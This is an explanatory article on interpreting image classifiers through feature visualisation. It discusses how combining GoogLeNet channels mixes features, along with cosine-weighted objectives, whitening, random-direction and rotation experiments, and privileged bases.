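# Why combining channels mixes features, and what that means for interpreting a neural network's units

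## What a channel is and how an image is made to represent it

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and scores it for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". The network has hidden layers between the pixels and the scores, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers. Nobody chooses what those numbers stand for. Training adjusts the network until its scores are good, but it doesn't produce a description of the network's parts.

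Interpretability research tries to describe what the parts of a trained network do. One of its main tools for image networks is feature visualisation, in which a researcher picks a part of the network and an optimisation algorithm builds an image that excites that part as strongly as possible. If the image fills with curves, the part probably detects curves. An image that contains both cat fur and car bodywork is harder to interpret. The researcher may have targeted two features at once, or the network may store two features in one place, and it isn't possible to tell which from the image alone.

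### A layer as a block of numbers

Much of the evidence comes from one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its input is a 224-by-224-pixel image with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all.

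GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so its layers apply learned detectors at every position of the picture. A detector computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below, and a function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. The weights are the same at every position, so a detector that responds to fur in the top left corner also responds to fur in the bottom right. The layer's output is therefore a block with a height, a width and a depth. In the layer mixed4e, the block measures 14 × 14 × 832 because 832 detectors each run at 196 positions.

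The number at position $x,y$ and depth $z$, written $h_{x,y,z}$, is a *neuron*, and its value on a given image is the neuron's activation. A *channel* is all the numbers at one depth $z$, across every position on the grid. It maps where in the picture one detector fired and how strongly. An *activation vector* is the 832 numbers at one position $x,y$, across every depth, and it describes one patch of the picture. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, draw the block as a cube and treat these as different ways of slicing it. Researchers often use "neuron" and "channel" loosely. For example, the "neuron" 4e:55 is channel 55 of mixed4e, at every position.

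An activation vector with 832 entries is a point in a space of 832 dimensions, called activation space. A *direction* in that space is a vector $v$ of 832 weights, and the dot product

$$h_{x,y}\cdot v=\sum_z v_z\,h_{x,y,z}$$

gives the reading along it. A single channel is the direction with a one at $z$ and zeros elsewhere. Put a one at two places and the direction is the sum of two channels. Weights can also be fractions, or negative.

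*Feature* has the least settled meaning of these terms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features, from single neurons to the components of circuits. It is less confusing to use *feature* for a property of the input, such as a curve, fur or a car wheel, and *direction* for how the network encodes it. That still leaves open which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively used properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They were unhappy with "any function of the input" because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", when the first seems to be a mixture. Describing features as entangled relies on the same intuition that some properties are mixtures of others.

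### The layers of GoogLeNet

Nine layers of GoogLeNet recur in this research. Each is an Inception module, which runs filters of several sizes in parallel and stacks their outputs into one block. Later papers put "mixed" before the original names, so module 3a becomes mixed3a. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made an optimised image for every channel in these layers, and the last column below summarises their remarks in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*.

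| Layer | Grid | Channels | What the channel images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | small, local textures |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | more complex textures, still local |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | complex patterns and some parts of objects, such as dog eyes |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | parts of objects with some surroundings, such as trees against sky |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
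| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | particular kinds of snout; some channels react to unrelated things |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | particular animal species; many channels react to several things |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | candles, balls, traffic lights, in images that are harder to read |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | mostly collages that make no sense |

The nine modules have 5,488 channels in total. Two pooling steps, which merge neighbouring positions, shrink the grid from 28 to 14 to 7 positions per side, so each position in a later layer covers more of the image.

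*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though the paper's authors didn't know why. Results that favour single channels in GoogLeNet may therefore not carry over to other networks.

### From noise to a picture

Feature visualisation leaves the network's weights alone and changes only the image:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network as far as the chosen layer and read off the target number, for instance one neuron's activation.
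3. Work back through the layers to the gradient: for every pixel value, the rate at which the target would rise if that value went up.
4. Move each pixel value a small step the way its gradient points.
5. Return to step 2.

For most of the images in *Feature Visualization* the loop ran 2,560 times.

Researchers also search collections of photographs for those that activate the channel most. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* explains why this isn't enough. If the top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, the channel could be responding to the dog, the ball or both. An optimised image starts with neither, and the procedure adds things to it only to make the unit fire more. For this reason, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) regards the result as causal evidence.

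What the picture looks like depends on the target number, or objective. For a single neuron the procedure maximises

$$h_{x,y,z}$$

and for a channel the sum over all positions,

$$\sum_{x,y}h_{x,y,z}.$$

A channel applies the same detector at every position, so the channel objective tends to repeat one pattern across the image, while the neuron objective produces a single copy. (Lucent's *Native Objectives*, the documentation of a feature visualisation library, defines the channel objective as an average. Dividing by a fixed number of positions doesn't change which image scores highest.) Most published images use the channel objective, but from layer mixed4c onwards the patterns are complex enough that the neuron objective's single copy is often easier to read.

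For a direction $v$, the objective is the dot product $h_{x,y}\cdot v$, at one position or summed over all of them. Channels with no weight in $v$ don't affect the dot product, so an image can score well while also strongly exciting many of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine of the angle between $h_{x,y}$ and $v$. Activity in those other channels widens the angle and lowers the score, so the changed objective favours images whose activation vector points closely along $v$.

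### Noise, and three ways to hold it down

The procedure fails when run exactly as listed. The activation climbs, but the image fills with fine speckle in which a person can recognise almost nothing, and careful tuning of the step size doesn't fix it. Nothing in the objective keeps the image close to a photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017) links the speckle to adversarial examples, inputs that provoke a strong response from a network without looking like the thing it is supposed to detect. Part of the cause is that pooling layers, and convolutions that skip positions, pass the gradient back unevenly, so some pixels change more than their neighbours and a checkerboard builds up step by step. The paper presents this as an important part of the explanation and says the rest is not fully understood.

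Jitter counters speckle, which depends on exact alignment with the network's grid. Before every step, the program shifts the image by a few random pixels and usually rotates and rescales it slightly. Patterns that work only when aligned with the grid lose their effect, but an eye remains recognizable after moving two pixels. The 2017 settings allowed large changes, with one shift of up to 16 pixels, another of up to 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and scalings of up to 5 per cent.

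Frequency penalties directly discourage fine detail. The program subtracts from the objective a term that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels (their "total variation"), or it blurs the image a little at each step. But a sharp edge is also a difference between neighbouring pixels, so the penalty suppresses real edges along with the noise.

A Fourier parameterisation stores the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine ripples. The program adjusts the coefficients of those waves rather than the pixels directly, and the coefficients are rescaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. In practice this slows the growth of fine ripples. The objective keeps the same peaks, but the image takes a different route up, and the route affects which of the very many peaks it ends on. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the climb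 or also steers it to different peaks.

Later methods take this approach further. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) keeps the strength of every wave fixed and optimises only the phases, which determine where the crests fall. *VITAL* (2025) aligns the visualisation with the statistics of real images and reports more understandable results than that method, supported by two user studies. The underlying difficulty remains. When Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the technique to an image generator in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, every channel in their calibration runs produced high-frequency noise unless the optimisation began from an image that already looked plausible.

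These constraints are together called regularisation. The more strongly they push the picture towards looking natural, the harder it is to tell whether something in it came from the channel or from the constraints.

### Two sources of a mixed picture

A picture that blends cat and car can come about in two ways, and people call both of them entanglement. The difference shows up in a short calculation. Suppose, as Elhage and colleagues do, that the network represents features linearly. Feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and if $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present in a patch, the activation vector is

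$$h=\sum_i x_i W_i.$$

This is a hypothesis about networks, with a fair amount of evidence behind it, and real activations may fit it only roughly. Granting it, the reading along any direction $v$ is

$$h\cdot v=\sum_i x_i\,(W_i\cdot v).$$

Each reading is a sum over features, with each feature weighted by the overlap between its direction and $v$. A reading is clean when one overlap is large and the others are close to zero.

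In the simplest case of a layer with two channels, the cat feature has the direction (1, 0) and the car feature (0, 1), so each channel carries one feature. A researcher who optimises an image for both channels at once uses $v$ = (1, 1). The objective is then $x_{cat}+x_{car}$, which adds together two features that the network represents separately. Optimising for one channel at a time keeps them separate.

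Now suppose training has put cat at (0.8, 0.6) and car at (0.6, 0.8). If the researcher optimises the first channel alone, $v$ = (1, 0), the objective is $0.8\,x_{cat}+0.6\,x_{car}$, which is again a sum of cat and car even though no channels were combined. Such a channel is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. Channel 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cats and cars, is the best-known example. Optimising one channel at a time doesn't separate the features here, because each channel is already a mixture. Optimising the direction $v$ = (0.8, −0.6) does, because the car term cancels exactly and leaves $0.28\,x_{cat}$, although the response to cat is weaker than before.

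In this example, a combination of two channels mixes fewer features than either channel alone, whereas in the earlier example it mixes more. So you can't infer how many features an objective mixes from the number of channels in it. The number of features depends on the direction of $v$ relative to the feature directions, which a researcher doesn't know in advance. If the layer stores more features than it has channels, which is called superposition, there may be no direction that isolates one feature from all the others.

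*Learned Features* calls a network completely entangled when no single channel detects a feature such as dog snouts and every channel contributes a little to detecting it. Channels in such a network are polysemantic, because if each feature is spread over many channels, each channel holds a piece of many features. A channel that responds to both golf balls and footballs, however, detects one coherent feature, "ball", of which these are two appearances, or *facets*. A picture that shows both therefore doesn't mix features that the network keeps separate.

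A sum can be large because all its terms are moderately large or because one of them is very large. Maximizing an objective that adds a cat term and a car term may therefore produce a blend, two separate objects, or a cat with no car. The last result could easily lead a researcher to conclude that the channel detects only cats.

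## Adding two channels of GoogLeNet and optimising one image

The simplest way to combine two channels is to add their objectives and optimise a single image for the total. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this with pairs of GoogLeNet channels in *Feature Visualization*. One channel responds to black-and-white pictures and another to mosaics, and the image optimised for their sum was a black-and-white mosaic. The result reminded them of arithmetic on word embeddings, where adding and subtracting word vectors can give the vector of a related word.

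Other pairs have no such convenient name. Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows one example, where two abstract patterns combine into a third with elements of both.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) describes an earlier version of the experiment on a different classifier, CaffeNet. The researchers optimised images to activate a neuron for bramblings (a kind of finch) together with a second neuron, which they changed each time. They got about 30 images that all activate the brambling neuron and suggested that the method could reveal new kinds of image a neuron responds to. But the second neuron also shaped each image, so an unfamiliar element in one of them may have nothing to do with bramblings.

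### What the sum does to the pixels

Write $x$ for the image and $h_i(x)$ for the activation of channel $i$. The joint objective with weights $w_i$ is

$$J(x)=\sum_i w_i\,h_i(x),$$

and because differentiation is linear, its gradient is

$$\nabla J(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nabla h_i(x).$$

This holds however complicated the network is. Each channel has its own gradient, a list of changes to the pixels that would raise that channel, and the optimiser adds these lists together before changing the image. Suppose brightening one pixel slightly would raise the first channel by 2 and lower the second by 1. With equal weights the total is +1, so the optimiser brightens the pixel even though this slightly lowers the second channel.

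The same thing can happen to the image as a whole. Call the two gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$. A small step of size $\varepsilon$ along their sum changes the first channel by about $\varepsilon(\|g_a\|^2+g_a\cdot g_b)$ and the second by about $\varepsilon(\|g_b\|^2+g_a\cdot g_b)$. If $g_a$ has length 3, $g_b$ has length 1 and their dot product is −2, the first channel rises by $7\varepsilon$ while the second falls by $\varepsilon$. The sum, which is what the optimisation maximises, still rises by $6\varepsilon$. Equal weights therefore don't give the channels equal influence on the image. The channel with the steeper gradient has more, and a conflict between the two can push the weaker one down.

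The total score doesn't show how much each channel contributed. A total of 12 might be 6 + 6 or 12 + 0. It's easy to run the finished image through the network again and read the channels separately, and anyone who publishes a joint image probably should. But these readings only measure how strongly each channel fired. They don't show which part of the image excited which channel or, if a channel is polysemantic, which of its features made it fire.

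Researchers still use the plain sum. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes a method that finds the neurons contributing to a classifier's prediction, optimises one image for the sum of their activations, and takes that image to represent the features those neurons encode. Optimising the sum does not guarantee that every selected neuron contributed to the image.

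### Side by side, or in the same place

Where two features end up depends on whether the objective covers whole channels or one position. For channels $a$ and $b$, the channel objective is

$$\sum_{x,y}\left(h_{x,y,a}+h_{x,y,b}\right),$$

where $x,y$ is again a position on the grid. Every position adds its own contribution. Fur on the left of the image can supply the $a$ terms and bodywork on the right the $b$ terms, without any patch that contains both. The objective for a single channel tends to fill the image with copies of one pattern, and with two channels the copies can be of two patterns.

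Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best pattern for either channel alone scores 10 at each position, and that the best joint pattern scores 4 on each channel, or 8 in total. A mixed4 layer has 196 positions, so an image filled with either single-channel pattern scores 1,960. Any patchwork of the two also scores 1,960, ignoring the borders where they meet. Because all these images score the same, the starting noise determines whether the picture shows one feature or both. If the best joint pattern instead scores 6 on each channel, an image filled with this fused pattern scores 2,352, which is more than any patchwork.

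The one-position objective, $h_{x,y,a}+h_{x,y,b}$, rules out a patchwork. Both neurons respond to the same patch of the image, so both features can appear only if they share that patch. In an early layer the patch is small, and two features can share it only by merging into one texture or shape. In later layers the patch covers much of the image and has room for two objects. When the features fit together badly, as in the case where the joint patch scores only 8, the best image contains only one of them.

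This helps to explain why the black-and-white mosaic works so well. One channel constrains the colours and the other the arrangement of the tiles, and a picture can satisfy both at every point. Cat fur and car bodywork each need particular surfaces and outlines, so they conflict at any single position. A joint image is a meaningful composite if a person can still name the parts and say how they combine. The black-and-white mosaic meets this test, but fur with a metallic sheen doesn't, because the first channel might respond to fur and the second to metal, or either one to both.

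Even a readable composite is weaker evidence of what the network detects than it seems. *Feature Visualization* shows the two channels separately next to the result, but someone who saw only the result could reasonably conclude that the network has a detector for black-and-white mosaics. A later layer may use that combination, but adding two channels by hand can't establish that it does.

### Interpolating between two channels

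A researcher can also shift the weight gradually from one channel to the other. The objective for a frame at stage $t$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, is

$$J_t=(1-t)\sum_{x,y}h_{x,y,a}+t\sum_{x,y}h_{x,y,b}.$$

The announcement of *Feature Visualization* shows six frames that lead from a channel for artistic patterns to one that seems to detect lizard eyes.

Frames made independently are hard to compare. Each one starts from its own random noise, so an eye in the top corner of one frame may turn up at the bottom of the next, and these changes of layout swamp the small differences that the weights cause. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) deals with this by building each frame from two sets of parameters, one unique to the frame and one common to all frames:

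$$P^i=\sigma\left(P^i_{\text{unique}}+P_{\text{shared}}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps the values into the range from 0 to 1. The shared part usually has a lower resolution, so it mostly determines where things appear. *Feature Visualization* combines shared and separate parameters with a small alignment term, which raises the score when the frames have similar activations in lower layers.

Shared parameters make aligned solutions easier to reach without changing the objective. An alignment term does change the objective, so a middle frame depends partly on the other frames. The smoothness of the sequence then comes from the researchers' choice of objective, and it is not evidence that the network has a continuous path from artistic patterns to lizard eyes.

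A weighted sum can also fail to pick out an image that excites both channels, even when one exists. Suppose the only images available have the activations (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). At $t=0.5$ they score 5, 5 and 4. At any other $t$, one of the first two scores more than 5, while the third still scores 4. No choice of weights therefore selects the third image.

All of these examples start with channels that somebody chose. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in *Feature Visualization* that they had ["almost no clue how to select meaningful directions"] and weren't sure that particularly meaningful directions exist. They added that interpolation shows a few directions interacting, when in reality hundreds do.

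### Rewarding the angle as well as the size

Choosing a direction is one problem. Getting an image that matches the chosen direction is another, and here there has been some progress. Take $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which weights two channels equally and has length one, and compare three images:

| Image | Activations | Dot product with $v$ | Cosine of the angle to $v$ | Dot product × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
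| A | (10, 0) | 7.07 | 0.71 | 5.0 |
| B | (6, 6) | 8.49 | 1.00 | 8.49 |
| C | (13, 0) | 9.19 | 0.71 | 6.5 |

Image C has the highest dot product, so a researcher who wanted both channels gets a picture of only one. Multiplying the dot product by the cosine gives $(h\cdot v)^2/(\|h\|\,\|v\|)$, and the balanced image B scores highest on this measure by a wide margin. The cosine alone isn't enough, because an image with activations (0.06, 0.06) has a cosine of 1 but barely excites either channel.

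*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* gives the general form:

$$\frac{(h_{x,y}\cdot v)^{n+1}}{\left(\|h_{x,y}\|\,\|v\|\right)^{n}}.$$

With $n=0$ this is the plain dot product, with $n=1$ it is the last column of the table, and higher values of $n$ reduce the score more when the angle is wide. At $n=4$ image C scores only 2.3. An image that excites only one channel can still beat B, but it needs an activation above 12 when $n=0$, above about 17 when $n=1$, and above 48 when $n=4$.

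When $n$ is odd, the numerator in the formula has an even power, so an activation vector pointing directly away from $v$ gets the same high score as one pointing along it. This matters when the researcher reads activations before the ReLU, where they can be negative. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the atlas article's results, uses the fourth power and replaces any value of the cosine term below 0.1 with 0.1. This avoids the problem and leaves a usable gradient when the starting image's activation vector points away from $v$.

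Stergiou (2021), in *The Mind's Eye*, tried a different correction. His method records the activations that real photographs produce in a layer, keeps the most active channels, and optimises an image for the dot product with that target. He observed that the dot product alone leads to more "feature entanglement", because many changes to the image would raise it. He therefore added a term that penalises the distance between the image's activations and the target. Distance and angle can rank images differently. For a target of (6, 6), an image at (12, 12) points in the target's direction but differs from it by 12 in total, while the one-sided image A differs by only 10. Stergiou's evidence consists of example images from several networks, so it is hard to say how much entanglement the extra term removes.

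The atlas article also recommends *whitening*. Some channels in a layer vary far more than others, and some rise and fall together, so the cloud of activation vectors is stretched in certain directions. Whitening rescales the space until the cloud is equally wide in all of them. In the notebook this takes three steps:

1. For every pair of channels, average the product of their activations over a large sample of activation vectors. The averages form a matrix $C$.
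2. Invert the matrix.
3. Optimise for $C^{-1}v$ in place of $v$.

If two channels are unrelated but one typically has activations ten times as large as the other's, whitening a direction that weighted them equally gives the channel with larger activations a hundredth of the other's weight. If their activations are equally large but tend to occur together, so that $C$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, the direction (1, 0) becomes (2.78, −2.22). Optimisation then favours an image that excites the first channel without the second. Whitened images are often clearer, perhaps because they leave out what the two channels have in common, but this is a guess. "Activation Atlas" reports that whitening can help, but that the phenomenon was not yet fully understood. Whitening also complicates interpretation, since the image represents $C^{-1}v$ instead of $v$, the direction the researcher started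 with.

Both corrections bring the image closer to a target direction, but they don't separate the features mixed in that direction. Suppose again that the network stores cat at (0.8, 0.6) and car at (0.6, 0.8), and a researcher optimises for $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which lies halfway between them. An equal blend of cat and car matches $v$ best, with a cosine of 1, but a cat alone or a car alone still has a cosine of 0.99. Even the fourth power lowers the score of the cat alone by only 4 per cent.

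### Which combinations are possible at all

The cosine-weighted objective can reach images that a weighted sum misses. In the example with (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), it selects (4, 4) for the balanced direction, even at $n=1$. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, used this property to study which pairs of features GoogLeNet can represent together. An image generator will draw a "broccoli elephant" on request, but a classifier can't be prompted in a comparable way. If two features never occur together in photographs, the reason may be that no such object exists or that the network computes the features in a way that makes them exclude each other, and the photographs can't show which. For example, if a network computed "pointy" as $x$ and "rounded" as $-x$, no image could activate both.

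They chose the pairs of neurons in a layer whose activations had the highest, lowest and closest-to-zero correlations across a sample of ImageNet photographs. They first optimised an image for each neuron alone and used its maximum activation to scale its axis. Then they set $n=4$ and optimised for 60 directions spaced evenly around the full circle, including those where one or both activations are negative. They used five random starts for each direction, which gave 300 images per pair.

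The clearest case of exclusion was the most negatively correlated pair in the early layer conv2d2, two neurons that respond to gratings in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely excite both, and the optimiser could hardly excite both either. The score collapsed only in the quadrant where both activations are positive, which is also the only quadrant where both signals pass through the ReLU that follows. Hamblin and colleagues suspect the network learned this constraint because the two neurons firing together would cause errors in later layers. Other pairs were also negatively correlated in photographs but showed no such collapse.

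Pairs with zero correlation also differed from each other. In one pair, raising one activation lowered the other in proportion, so the reachable combinations lay on a straight line from (1, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Every point on that line has the same total, so maximising a plain sum would not favour a balanced image. In another pair, both neurons could come close to their individual maxima in the same image, so maximising the sum would lead to a balanced image without any correction.

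The study is a conference poster that shows a handful of pairs. A failed search doesn't prove that an image is impossible, because five random starts might all miss it. A successful search is also ambiguous, because two neurons can fire together in response to a single feature they share. For example, if cat is at (0.8, 0.6) and car is at (0.6, 0.8), a cat feature of strength 10 with no car gives activations of (8, 6).

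The same three researchers, with Srijani Saha, found some related evidence for a learned constraint. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin et al., 2024) traces what excites and what suppresses a curve detector in the same network, channel 379 of mixed3b. Curves in one orientation excite it and curves in the opposing orientation suppress it. In some photographs the excitation and suppression arise at different positions, and in others at the same position. But the researchers also found that, in small trained networks, overlapping feature directions can produce the same pattern of excitation and suppression even when the features are unrelated. Suppression alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to keep two features apart.

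Testing every pair in a layer with 512 channels this way would take more than 39 million optimisations, because there are 130,816 pairs and each needs 300 images. Testing combinations of three would add to that total. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle end by asking how researchers should select the features to combine.

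## Random directions compared with single channels

A researcher who doesn't know which channels to combine can pick the weights at random. This also tests whether there is good reason to interpret a layer one channel at a time. If a random weighted sum of channels is as easy to interpret as a single channel, the channels are one set of directions among many, and a list of what each one detects describes an arbitrary choice of axes.

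### Top images for random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made this comparison on two networks. One was a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The other was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier that is older and has fewer layers than GoogLeNet. They didn't optimise any images. For each unit $i$ they searched images that the network had not trained on for those with the highest value of

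$$h(x)\cdot e_i,$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$ and $e_i$ is the direction of unit $i$ alone. Then they replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$ and searched again.

Szegedy and colleagues put the images that scored highest on each unit or random direction in a row, and described what the images in each row had in common. In the digit network, one unit seemed to respond to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the rows for both units and random directions also looked meaningful. They concluded that the units are no better than a random set of axes for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning probably lies in the space as a whole.

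The evidence in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" is thin, though. The paper relies on judging the rows by eye, gives no score, and doesn't report how many rows made no sense. Its descriptions are also flexible. It describes one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction has a similar either-or label. Someone who allows "or" can find a description for nearly any row.

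Rows for any direction are also likely to look coherent because a trained digit network gives similar activation vectors to similar digits, so the vectors form clusters. The top ten images for a direction $v$ will tend to come from whichever cluster extends furthest along it, so the row looks coherent even if $v$ has no particular meaning for the network. Szegedy and colleagues noted that this kind of analysis doesn't explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

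### Counting concept detectors

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with a score. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel in the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

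The scoring treats each unit as if its only job were to mark where a concept appears:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels at or above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
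5. Count the unit as a detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, and name it after that concept.

Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 2,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The IoU is 200/2,800, or about 0.07, so the unit passes. The cut-off is low, but the fixed threshold in step 2 makes high scores impossible for common concepts. If a concept covers 10 per cent of the pixels and the unit marks 0.5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.05 even when every marked pixel is correct. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

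To check the automatic labels, the researchers showed people 15 images, highlighting the regions where a unit responded most strongly, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, conv5, people accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The score is therefore most trustworthy in the late layer, where the main experiment was done.

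### Rotating a layer

That experiment used an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, whose conv5 layer has 256 channels. Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation $Q$, a 256-by-256 matrix that turns the activation space while preserving all lengths and angles, and replaced each activation vector $h$ with $Qh$. Every channel of the rotated layer is a weighted sum of all 256 original channels.

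The rotation reduced the number of concepts that turned up by 80 per cent, as we would expect if training had lined up concepts with channels. If most directions in the space were interpretable, the rotation should have changed which concepts turned up but not how many.

They also rotated the layer gradually, using fractional powers $Q^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The number of detectors declined as the rotation grew. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two further AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the scene network, which had started with more, lost more.

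The 80 per cent fall is in the number of *different* concepts that the layer detects. If ten channels detect ten different concepts and the ten rotated directions all detect sky, the count falls from ten to one, although every direction is still a detector. So the result doesn't mean that a random direction is one-fifth as likely as a channel to be interpretable. The scoring also misses any direction that matches something people would recognise but Broden doesn't label. And it uses only the top 0.5 per cent of activations, which may be unrepresentative. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) warns that a high threshold can make a space look uninterpretable when it is interpretable at lower activations, or the other way round.

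The rotation costs the classifier nothing. Call the rest of the network $g$, so that its output is $g(h)$. A modified network that receives the rotated vector $r=Qh$ can compute

$$g'(r)=g(Q^{T}r)=g(Q^{T}Qh)=g(h),$$

because $Q^T$ undoes the rotation. The two networks give the same answer on every image, while one has far fewer concept detectors in this layer. Classification accuracy therefore can't tell anyone whether a network's channels are interpretable.

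Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer. They froze the lower part of a scene-trained AlexNet, reset the three layers above it and retrained them, once with the original activations and once with rotated ones. Accuracy rose from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent with the original activations and to 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

### How both findings can be right

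Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert discussed the two studies in *Feature Visualization* and found their experience broadly consistent with both. Random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than channels did. They gave no counts and hand-picked interpretable random directions for their illustration. Neither rotation experiment used GoogLeNet, so their remark is suggestive at best for that network.

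The two studies also measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether the few images that activate a direction most strongly resemble each other, while Network Dissection measured whether a direction responds to one concept, and little else, across a whole dataset. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the best head detector after rotation had top images that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the full dataset was lower than that of the best single channel.

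A random direction can easily look like a detector for one feature at its highest readings but mix features at lower ones, even if each channel carries exactly one feature. In a 256-channel layer, a random direction of length one has a typical weight of about 0.06, and its largest weight is usually a little under 0.2. Suppose the largest positive weights are 0.18 on a wheel channel and 0.12 on a pillow channel, both channels peak at 100, and each patch contains either a wheel or a pillow but never both. If we ignore the other channels, the strongest wheel produces a reading of 18 and the strongest pillow produces 12. Every patch with a reading above 12 therefore contains a wheel, and someone who looks only at the top images will call the direction a wheel detector. But a reading of 9 could come from a wheel at 50 or a pillow at 75.

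This would explain the 2013 results without implying that random directions are as good as single channels. It also means that a coherent set of top images is weak evidence for any direction, including a single channel.

### Why a network's own axes matter

It isn't obvious why training should favour the channels at all. In a purely linear network it would have no reason to. Say one layer multiplies its input by a matrix $A$ and the next multiplies the result by $B$. Replace $A$ with $QA$ and $B$ with $BQ^T$, and the output stays the same:

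$$BQ^{T}QAx=BAx.$$

The hidden layer has rotated, but the network still computes the same function, so the function gives no reason to treat one set of axes as the right one.

ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with the values $h=(5,-5)$ before ReLU, and the rotation

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating first gives $Qh=(7,1)$. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone. Applying ReLU first gives $(5,0)$, which the rotation then turns into $(3,4)$:

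$$\text{ReLU}(Qh)=(7,1),\qquad Q\,\text{ReLU}(h)=(3,4).$$

A rotation before the ReLU can't be undone after it, because the order of the two operations affects the result. Swapping neurons or multiplying each by a positive number can be undone after the ReLU, but neither change mixes the neurons. Elhage and colleagues call axes that a network's design singles out in this way a *privileged basis*.

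Mixing features before a ReLU can lose information. Suppose a patch contains a wheel and a pillow, each at strength 5. With one neuron per feature, the values are $(5,5)$, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the network stores the features along the rotated axes, the values are $(-1,7)$, and ReLU turns them into $(0,7)$. A later layer can't recover the −1, so it can't compute the exact strengths of the wheel and the pillow. Giving each feature its own neuron avoids this loss, which favors lining up features with channels during training. Training doesn't always produce that alignment, though, and GoogLeNet's channel for cats and cars is an exception.

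The unchanged accuracy in the rotation experiment is consistent with this. The modified network rotates the vector back before doing anything else, so every ReLU still acts along the original axes. The retrained network could do something similar because its first new layer starts with weighted sums, which can undo a rotation.

Szegedy and colleagues supported their view with a comparison to word vectors, whose directions carry meaning even though the whole set can be rotated freely. But word vectors have this freedom because they are usually trained using dot products, which rotation doesn't change, whereas a layer with a ReLU can't be rotated freely.

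How closely features follow the channels also seems to depend on training. Zhou and colleagues trained three AlexNets from different random starts and found similar numbers of detectors in each, so the alignment is probably not luck. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard range during training, raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but significantly reduced the number of detectors. They guessed that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns, though batch normalisation doesn't mix channels itself, because it treats each one separately.

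### Principal components as a stronger rival

Random directions are a weak baseline for single channels. Channels could be much easier to interpret than random directions and still be harder to interpret than carefully chosen ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that dimensionality reduction methods often find combinations of neurons that encode single features.

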